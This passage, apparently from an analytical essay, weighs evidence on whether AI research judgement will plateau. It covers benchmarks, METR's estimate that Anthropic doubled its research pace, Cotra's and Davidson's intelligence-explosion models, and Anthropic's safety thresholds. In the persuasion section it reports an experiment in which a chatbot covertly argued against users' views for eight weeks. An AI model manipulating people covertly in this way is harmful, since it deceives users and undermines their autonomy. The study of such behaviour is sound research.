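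A defender of Ord could answer that the task was only partly verifiable. His argument concerns results that a program can mark quickly and with little compute, but here each score required training a model. RLVR needs many attempts at each problem. A group of eight attempts, each using Epoch's full budget, would take 24,000 GPU-hours and produce one small update on one problem. Developers could not afford to teach research the way they taught competition mathematics. The agents in Anthropic's weak-to-strong project got quick feedback and did far better, so the compute and time needed for feedback may explain part of the difference.

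Epoch's comparison is also demanding. Researchers around the world try many training methods, and Epoch chose one that had worked well enough to publish. A typical researcher who had never heard of SDPO, given 3,000 GPU-hours, might well have achieved 15% of its gain or less. Without a test of typical researchers, the result shows that the models can't reliably reproduce a successful invention, but not how far they are below an ordinary researcher.

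This test also can't show a rate of improvement. GPT-6 Astra scored higher than Sol, but Epoch thinks this was mostly because Astra remembered the paper. A test of invention goes out of date once the answer gets into the training data, so each new generation of models needs a new problem, and two problems are rarely equally hard. Owen and Bye write that recent models score far better than models would have a year earlier, but they offer this as a general impression of fast progress. Epoch plans to repeat the method with other inventions, and an average over many of them would be a better basis for a trend.

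### Two unpublished research questions

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) tested agents on two research questions whose results had not yet been published, so that they could not rely on memorised answers. The agents did all the engineering on both projects, but the researchers who had originally worked on the questions rejected both results.

This is one of the few tests that came close to a complete research project judged by an expert. Turning working code into a finding that a specialist accepts takes some judgement, and the agents evidently did not have enough of it. They could do the engineering, so this test shows the gap more clearly than Epoch's, where the models also had trouble with implementation.

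However, two projects is a very small sample. The original researchers had their own answers to the same questions and may have been hard to satisfy with a different approach. Specialists also reject much of the work other people do, and it would help to know how often they would have accepted a graduate student's project done with the same instructions. The study tested agents only in mid-2026, so it doesn't show whether earlier agents would have done worse.

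### Real work inside companies

On 18 November, two days before METR's update, OpenAI reported that its models do worse on tasks its employees give them than on the tasks in METR's original set, which are easier to do and to verify. Newsroom America notes that people disagree about how to interpret this. An employee's request is often vaguer than a benchmark task and depends on things the company knows but hasn't written down, and the result may be harder to check. Because real tasks differ from benchmark tasks in all these ways, we can't tell from the gap how much of it is due to verifiability.

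The writer and investor Ramez Naam has tried to measure this gap using internal figures that OpenAI and Google published. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), he compares time horizons at an 80% success rate, which is stricter than METR's usual 50%. On real work, the horizons were about nine minutes for Google's model and, after an adjustment, 16 minutes for OpenAI's. He calculates that estimates based on METR's tasks would be roughly six hours for Google's model and nine hours for OpenAI's, or 41 and 33 times as long.

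Naam mostly leaves Anthropic out of the comparison because Anthropic has published less detail than OpenAI and redacted most of the key evidence from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

Naam estimated the METR figures in his ratios from models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), rather than taking them directly from METR's tests. For the best models of 1 September, he gets a horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% success, but in November METR reported about the same number of hours at 50% success. In the example with β at 0.7, a model with a 27-hour horizon at 50% would have a horizon of about 7 hours at 80%. The conversion may therefore overstate what METR would have measured by a factor of about four. Naam puts the gap for these models at 133 times for OpenAI's figures and 177 times for Google's. Dividing by four would still leave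 large gaps, of about 33 and 44 times.

The 80% standard makes the comparison fragile in another way, because real work includes tasks that no worker could complete as assigned. An employee may ask for a bug fix in code that has no bug, or for figures that don't exist. Suppose a share q of the tasks are like this. To succeed 80% of the time overall, the model then has to complete a share 0.8 / (1 − q) of the rest. For a model with H at 27 hours and β at 0.7, the horizon would change as follows:

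| Tasks nobody could complete | Horizon at 80% success |
|---|---|
| None | 6.8 hours |
| 10% | 3.4 hours |
| 15% | 1.7 hours |
| 19% | 21 minutes |

If 20% or more of the tasks were impossible, the model would have no 80% horizon, even if it were perfect at everything else. Naam discusses impossible tasks among the objections to his argument. The shares used here are invented, but the calculation shows that the same model could have a horizon of several hours on a clean set of tasks and of minutes on a messy one. Naam's ratios alone therefore don't show that AI is dozens of times less capable than METR thinks.

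Naam also says that the real-work horizon inside OpenAI grew far more slowly between June and October than forecasts based on METR's chart would predict. This is closer to the evidence Ord needs, because it follows the same kind of work over time. But four months is a short period, and employees probably changed what they asked for. As a model improves, people give it harder jobs that they used to do themselves, so its measured success can stay almost flat even as it becomes more useful. Anthropic's session success rate has the same weakness, although it rose steeply. To separate the effect of a better model from that of a harder workload, a company would have to give each new model the same saved sample of real requests.

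Epoch tried something similar to a fixed sample. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from the work of Epoch's staff and compared the results with the standard Epoch expects of its employees. None of the six met that standard, not even Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which have the highest scores on Epoch's capabilities index.

Hong's result is a useful warning about that index, because the models that score highest on it still could not do the work of Epoch, which compiles it. But a pass mark gives little information about progress. Six models that all fail may have missed by small or large margins, and the strongest may have come much closer to passing than the weakest. If Epoch gives the same tasks to next year's models, the 2026 failures will provide a baseline for measuring the rate of progress.

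### Persuading people

Models have done much better at persuasion, although no program can check whether an argument is persuasive. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money.

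If a capability plateaus, it can't do so below the level models have already reached. In persuasion, models have passed the experts in the study, so any ceiling must be above those experts. This is a clear counterexample to the idea that AI will remain below skilled people at everything a program can't mark. Ord did not go that far, but his guess would keep people in charge of research only if AI had such a ceiling.

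Persuasion is an unusually favourable case for AI, however, because success depends only on the person's reaction, such as donating or changing their mind, and is known at once. Developers also train models on people's preferences between answers, which probably gives the models a lot of practice at being convincing. A bad research plan with good arguments would win over a reader just as a good plan would. High persuasion scores are therefore little evidence that research judgement will follow, but they lend some support to Ord's suspicion that models learn to write answers people find convincing.

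The setting also makes a big difference to how persuasive a chatbot is. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) ran an experiment with 3,160 people in which a chatbot covertly argued against each user's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, opinion had moved by the equivalent of one percentage point. It moved by 21 points after a single conversation in which the chatbot argued openly.

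The covert version was more like a long project, in which the chatbot had to wait for opportunities and use them over two months. Its small effect could mean that models are bad at this, or that people rarely discussed the policy with the chatbot and so gave it few chances to say anything. Telling which explanation is right would require a comparison with human persuaders working under the same conditions.

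### Predicting events

Forecasting is closer to research judgement, because a forecaster has to decide which evidence to trust and how much weight to give it. It is also slow to check, since nobody can score a forecast until the outcome is known.

One result is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill. A common way to score a forecast is to square the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives an event a 70% chance scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if it happens and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it doesn't. Even if 70% is exactly right, the forecaster has a 30% chance of getting the worse score. Separating skill from luck takes many questions, which forecasting contests provide.

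In September 2026, AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to people and machines. No AI had won it before, according to AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026). *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) describes a separate Metaculus comparison on questions from May to August. A team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. The gap had been similarly small that spring, down from 20 points a year before.

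The bots almost closed the gap within about a year, which is the best evidence since June of fast improvement at a task where feedback is slow. This counts against any version of Ord's argument in which delayed results alone keep AI well behind people. It fits his July remarks somewhat better, since he said then that AI would learn such skills eventually, but late.

The bots' progress at forecasting does not carry over easily to choosing a research programme. Every forecasting question eventually gets an answer, whatever was forecast, and thousands of old questions already have one. A developer can therefore let a model practise on them without waiting, as long as it doesn't know what happened. A choice between research programmes doesn't show how the dropped one would have turned out, and a laboratory makes far too few of these choices to average out the luck. A model might become an excellent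 forecaster and help researchers by estimating which experiments will work, but it would still need some other way of deciding which results would be worth having.

The near-ties in spring and summer could be the start of a plateau at the level of the best people, roughly where Ord would expect one from his argument about learning from human text. The bots could equally be drawing level before they move ahead, as their win in the Metaculus Cup might suggest. Two rounds are not enough to tell. Later rounds will be hard to interpret too, because some events are close to unpredictable, and if the bots' scores flatten, it may be because no one could forecast much better.

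## What the dispute means for forecasts of automated AI research

Forecasts of a very rapid rise in AI capabilities usually assume that AI will take over AI research, including the choice of what to study. This helps explain why Ord called Anthropic's sentence crucial. The essay gives it as the main reason to think a stall unlikely, and research judgement is the part of the work that people still do. If AI's judgement levels off well below that of good researchers, people will still have to supply it, and forecasts will depend on how much that slows the rest of the work.

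### How much a small human share matters

Anthropic itself brings up Amdahl's law, a rule from computing. The part of a job that doesn't get faster limits how much faster the whole job can get. If a share h of the work stays at human speed and the rest runs s times as fast, then

total speed-up = 1 / (h + (1 − h) / s)

Suppose a research project takes 100 days, 95 for programming and running experiments and 5 for deciding what to try. If AI does the programming and experiments ten times as fast, the project takes 9.5 + 5 = 14.5 days, which is 6.9 times as fast. Even if AI did that work instantly, the 5 days of deciding would remain, so the project could be at most 20 times as fast.

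| Share of work that stays at human speed | Speed-up if the rest is 10× faster | Speed-up if the rest is 100× faster | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.2× | 50× | 100× |
| 5% | 6.9× | 16.8× | 20× |
| 10% | 5.3× | 9.2× | 10× |
| 25% | 3.1× | 3.9× | 4× |
| 50% | 1.8× | 2.0× | 2× |

When people do a quarter of the work, making the AI part 100 times faster instead of 10 times faster adds little to the overall speedup. Anthropic's essay describes setting the direction as a "single-digit fraction" of the work, but gives no measurement. A share of 1% would limit the overall speedup to 100 times, and a share of 9% would limit it to about 11 times.

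The human part also takes up a larger share of the project's time as the rest speeds up, growing from a twentieth to more than a third in the example. Wiblin, in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, makes a similar point about AI companies, where staff spend less of their time programming as models do more of it. He thinks some of the long, messy tasks in AI research could easily lag many years behind programming. He counts the gap between clean and messy work among the four biggest open questions in forecasting artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with roughly the full range of human abilities.

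Amdahl's formula underestimates the possible speedup in some ways. It assumes that the steps happen one after another, but a researcher can plan the next project while Claude works on the current one. It also assumes that AI doesn't help with the human part. A model with mediocre judgement might still rule out the worst options and halve the time people spend deciding, which would raise the maximum speedup from 20 times to 40 times.

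In other ways, the formula is too optimistic. Faster work can create more for people to judge. Anthropic reports that human code review became a bottleneck as Claude wrote more code, and that its staff now have far more ideas than they can pursue. If the 5 days of deciding grew to 10 because people had more results to read, the project would go only 5.1 times as fast. The formula also leaves out whether the project is worth doing and how much computing power it needs. A training run that takes a week on a given set of chips will take a week whether a person or an AI starts it.

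### Progress without research judgement

Anthropic answers the objection that the remaining human work matters most by saying that AI rarely advances through sudden insights. Ideas as important as the Transformer arrive years apart, and in between, researchers mostly scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again. Claude is already good at this kind of work. Anthropic quotes Edison's remark that genius is 1% inspiration and 99% perspiration, and argues that AI is automating the perspiration.

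The essay adds that even if Claude never acquires good research taste, people could spend most of their time setting the direction while Claude did the rest. Anthropic calls this a conservative reading of its evidence and says it still implies "compounding acceleration".

That is plausible for a while, but Amdahl's law suggests the compounding would fade. Suppose people keep 5% of the work and AI doubles its speed on the rest every year, starting from ten times human speed. The total speed-up would go from 6.9 times to 10.3, then 13.6, then 16.2. The first doubling makes research about 50% faster, and the third makes it only 19% faster. For a year or two, this path would look much like one on which AI was going to take over all the work.

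Choosing experiments well may also matter more when AI can program them quickly. The essay notes that once Claude can run experiments, the question becomes which ones are worth running, since they still use computing power. For example, a laboratory might have enough computing power to run 100 experiments a month, and enough staff time to program 100. If one idea in 50 works, it gets about two successes. If AI then does almost all the programming, the laboratory might have 1,000 experiments ready to run on the same computers, of which 20 would work. Picking 100 at random would still give it about two successes, while picking with perfect judgement would give it all 20.

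How far this goes depends on how much compute an experiment needs. If the laboratory could test all 1,000 ideas on tiny models first, it would need much less judgement, as Wen and colleagues suggested after their agents succeeded with ideas that people had expected to fail. But some ideas work only at large scale, and nobody can test a thousand ideas at that scale. The argument about incremental progress also assumes that researchers can tell whether a fix worked. They usually can when success is measured by a benchmark score, but this is less clear when the goal is a model with better judgement.

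### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best outside evidence on how much AI is already speeding up AI research came from METR on 5 November 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks without payment, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, adds that they neither requested nor received access to Anthropic's unreleased models.

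METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Most, but not all, of the team agreed with the central estimate.

The published part of the case comes from Anthropic's version of the ECI.

| Estimate | Speed since October 2025, compared with before |
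|---|---|
| Main analysis of Anthropic's index | 1.9× |
| 95% confidence interval for that figure | 1.5× to 2.8× |
| Other reasonable ways of analysing the data | 1.1× to 2.9× |
| Including models from all developers | 1.4× |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2× |

Brinsa explains that the confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models or assumptions about task difficulty. Most of the alternatives METR tried fitted the data about equally well.

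METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the increase by October 2026, and that other factors had played a large part in late 2025. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, but that they now try far more with AI. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Anthropic's staff had no consensus on how much of the speed-up came from AI.

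METR's finding covers only well-specified tasks. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, also notes that much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers, so it is uncertain how far the result applies to more complex work. Some reports left this limit out of their opening summary. AP (2026), for instance, began by reporting that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. Ord already accepted that AI was advancing quickly on tasks with clear answers, so a doubling of speed on those tasks doesn't contradict him.

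The assessment is relevant to Anthropic's reply about incremental progress. If METR is right, AI has contributed heavily to a doubling of the pace while people were choosing most research directions. In that case, AI models' poor research judgement hasn't prevented a large acceleration, though it might limit the next one.

METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the following year. Outsiders can't fully check this because Anthropic redacted the analysis of several specific bottlenecks and most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that neither its researchers nor Anthropic's were sure how to combine them. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed that the redactions made the work harder to check, but argued that the details could show other labs how to go faster.

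Anthropic's statements had moved in the same direction. In its public risk report in August, the company acknowledged a substantial speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the document's indicators, so the public wording was accurate but not very informative.

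### Catch-up growth

Ord has questioned METR's estimate because its error bars are wide and some of the acceleration may be catch-up growth. The published numbers give both doubts some support. At the low end of the estimate, the new pace would be only 1.1 times the old one, which is hardly an acceleration.

Catch-up growth could have happened in two ways. Anthropic may have had an unusually slow period before late 2025, which would make an ordinary pace afterwards look fast. It may also have adopted methods that other companies already used, as its delayed improvement on Epoch's public index suggests. Either would produce a burst of progress that ends once the company catches up.

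The lower figure of 1.4 for all developers together fits this suspicion, though Bot Mutiny reports that METR interprets it in two ways. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' capabilities, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. The first interpretation would mean that part of the acceleration never happened. Lowering 1.9 to 1.4 would require Anthropic's true pace before October 2025 to have been about 36% higher than the index recorded.

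A jump is also possible. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart with a sudden rise when the larger Mythos models arrived, followed by a line 1.63 times as steep as the one before. This matched the data quite well. Each further jump of this kind would require a still larger model, whereas a steeper line could continue as AI improved the research itself. METR's data on newer unreleased models make a lasting change look more likely than a jump alone, and even dprkay's version includes an acceleration.

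Catch-up therefore explains the start of the acceleration better than it explains all of it. METR seems to agree, since it gave other factors a large role in late 2025 and AI the main role a year later. But it based the second judgement partly on evidence that isn't public. Catch-up and AI assistance could each account for a doubling, but they lead to very different forecasts for 2027.

### Cotra's estimate of the speed-up in labour

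Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the assessment, thinks it is the most important news about AI risk in a couple of years. She argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more than that.

Cotra reasons that models improve through more training compute and better methods for using it. Training compute is growing no faster than before, so better methods have to supply the whole acceleration. Suppose each used to contribute 0.5 to a total growth rate of 1. For the total to double to 2 while compute still contributes 0.5, methods have to contribute 1.5, three times as much as before. If methods used to contribute two-thirds of the growth, they have to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three times to allow for uncertainty about the size of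 the speed-up and AI's part in it.

Researchers also need computing power to test their methods. Cotra assumes that labour and experiments matter about equally, using a standard formula from economics called Cobb–Douglas:

research output = √(labour × experiment compute)

With the same experiment compute, doubling the output takes 4 times the labour, and tripling it takes 9 times. Good ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which they are now doing faster, so she raises the current figure to perhaps 10.

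Anthropic's staff gave a similar number in informal emoji polls on Slack, saying on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. People can feel 12 times faster because they program so quickly, while still taking as long as ever to decide what to program. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, which Ryan Greenblatt wrote in April, uses a stricter standard. It counts a fourfold speed-up only if AI is as useful as having employees do everything four times faster, including meetings and thinking. Greenblatt thought it very unlikely that Anthropic had reached even a fourfold speed-up by that standard.

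Cotra also means the stricter standard. She compares a tenfold speed-up to a researcher living through ten days for each day that passes outside. By Amdahl's law, AI can produce an equivalent speed-up only if less than a tenth of the original work stays at human speed. So if the tenfold figure is right, Anthropic's "single-digit fraction" is probably right too.

The estimate of today's speed-up doesn't depend on AI having good judgement, but AI would need it for the speed-up to continue as extrapolated. The Cobb–Douglas production function has only one term for labour, so in it AI can keep adding to the total by doing more of what it is good at. Cotra writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) within a year. Getting there so quickly would be much harder if people had to keep supplying a fixed part of the labour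 at human speed.

A rough calculation combines her formula with Amdahl's law. It assumes that AI does its part of the research instantly, that experiment compute grows no faster than before, and that ideas don't become harder to find at a faster rate.

| Human share of research labour | Limit on the speed-up in labour | Limit on the pace of AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100× | 5.5× to 7× |
| 5% | 20× | 2.7× to 3.3× |
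| 10% | 10× | 2.1× to 2.4× |

If humans still do 5% of the work, labour can speed up by at most 20 times, and methods by at most √20, or about 4.5 times. If methods used to supply half of all progress, overall progress can be at most 0.5 × 4.5 + 0.5, or about 2.7 times as fast as before. If they supplied two-thirds, the limit is about 3.3 times.

The pace in the bottom row is hardly above the one METR has already estimated. On these assumptions, a small amount of work that AI can't take over would stop the acceleration fairly soon, though progress would continue at the faster pace. Anthropic could exceed these limits if people plan and supervise in parallel, but harder ideas or a shortage of chips could keep it below them.

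### Davidson's feedback loop

Tom Davidson, of the research organisation Forethought, distinguishes two forecasts that people often conflate. The first is that AI will soon fully automate AI research. The second is that progress will then keep accelerating until it produces superintelligence, a process he calls an intelligence explosion. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) regards the assessment as strong evidence for the first forecast and moderate evidence for the second.

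He describes the second forecast as a loop. A higher score on the capabilities index gives a company more research labour, which increases its total research effort, and that effort raises the score again. An explosion happens only if the loop is strong enough to accelerate even without extra compute.

Davidson concludes that the first step is much stronger than he had thought, since about two years of normal progress on the index brought a great deal of extra labour. He changed his mind only slightly about the second step. A doubled pace without faster growth in training compute counts against the most extreme view, that extra labour barely helps, but not against his own more moderate worry that a shortage of compute could cap progress at several times today's pace. He also raised his estimate of the third step a little, because some of the recent progress seems to have come from AI research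 being easier than expected. He thinks an explosion "could still go either way".

Judgement matters mainly in the first step of his argument. He adjusts labour for quality, so a model with poor research judgement counts for less, but the index contains few tests of such judgement. If Ord is right, models could keep scoring higher on the index while the extra labour they supplied was increasingly of the same kind, and each further point would help a research team less.

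Davidson first wrote, in a LessWrong post on 12 November, that AI was already much better at AI research than he had realised. Six days later he changed this to say that AI was causing much more of a speed-up, and added that the cause might be stronger help with programming, better performance at research, or something else. The later version is easier to defend, because a large speed-up in programming could account for much of what METR found and would be little evidence about whether AI was becoming a better researcher.

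### Which forecasts would change

Ord's guess would affect these forecasts only if AI's research judgement levelled off well below that of good researchers, so the table assumes it does.

| Forecast | Would it change if Ord is right? |
|---|---|
| AI keeps getting better at programming and well-specified experiments | No |
| AI companies speed up while people set the direction | Not at first, but the acceleration would fade |
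| AI nearly automates AI research by the end of 2027 | Yes, it would probably come later |
| AI designs its successors without people | Yes, it would need a new method or a better source of judgement |
| Progress explodes once AI research is fully automated | No, but the starting point would come later or not at all |

The third forecast is Benjamin Todd's, reported by Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement.) Todd extended Anthropic's internal data on AI research and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. This extrapolation assumes, as Anthropic's sentence does, that AI will take over the remaining human work in the same way it took over the rest. Ord's objection applies most strongly to this forecast, because the last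 few per cent of the work may be different in kind.

Ord's guess doesn't undermine Davidson's second forecast, which assumes that AI can already do all of AI research and therefore has enough judgement to do so. If Ord is right, full automation is less likely in the near future, but what would happen after it is unchanged.

Safety rules may need attention before any of these forecasts comes true. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI", which the company meets when overall progress is twice as fast as it was before AI contributed much, and automation is a plausible cause. Anthropic said in its share sale documents that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, and Cotra thinks it already has. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's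 mid-July models were low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

The policy refers to overall capabilities, while METR's estimate covers well-specified tasks. If other abilities are improving more slowly, as Ord believes, Anthropic could reach a doubling on its index before reaching one in overall capabilities. This gap would be a weak reason to wait, because some of the dangers come from abilities that are easy to check. In its first weeks in a security project, Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious software vulnerabilities without needing research judgement.
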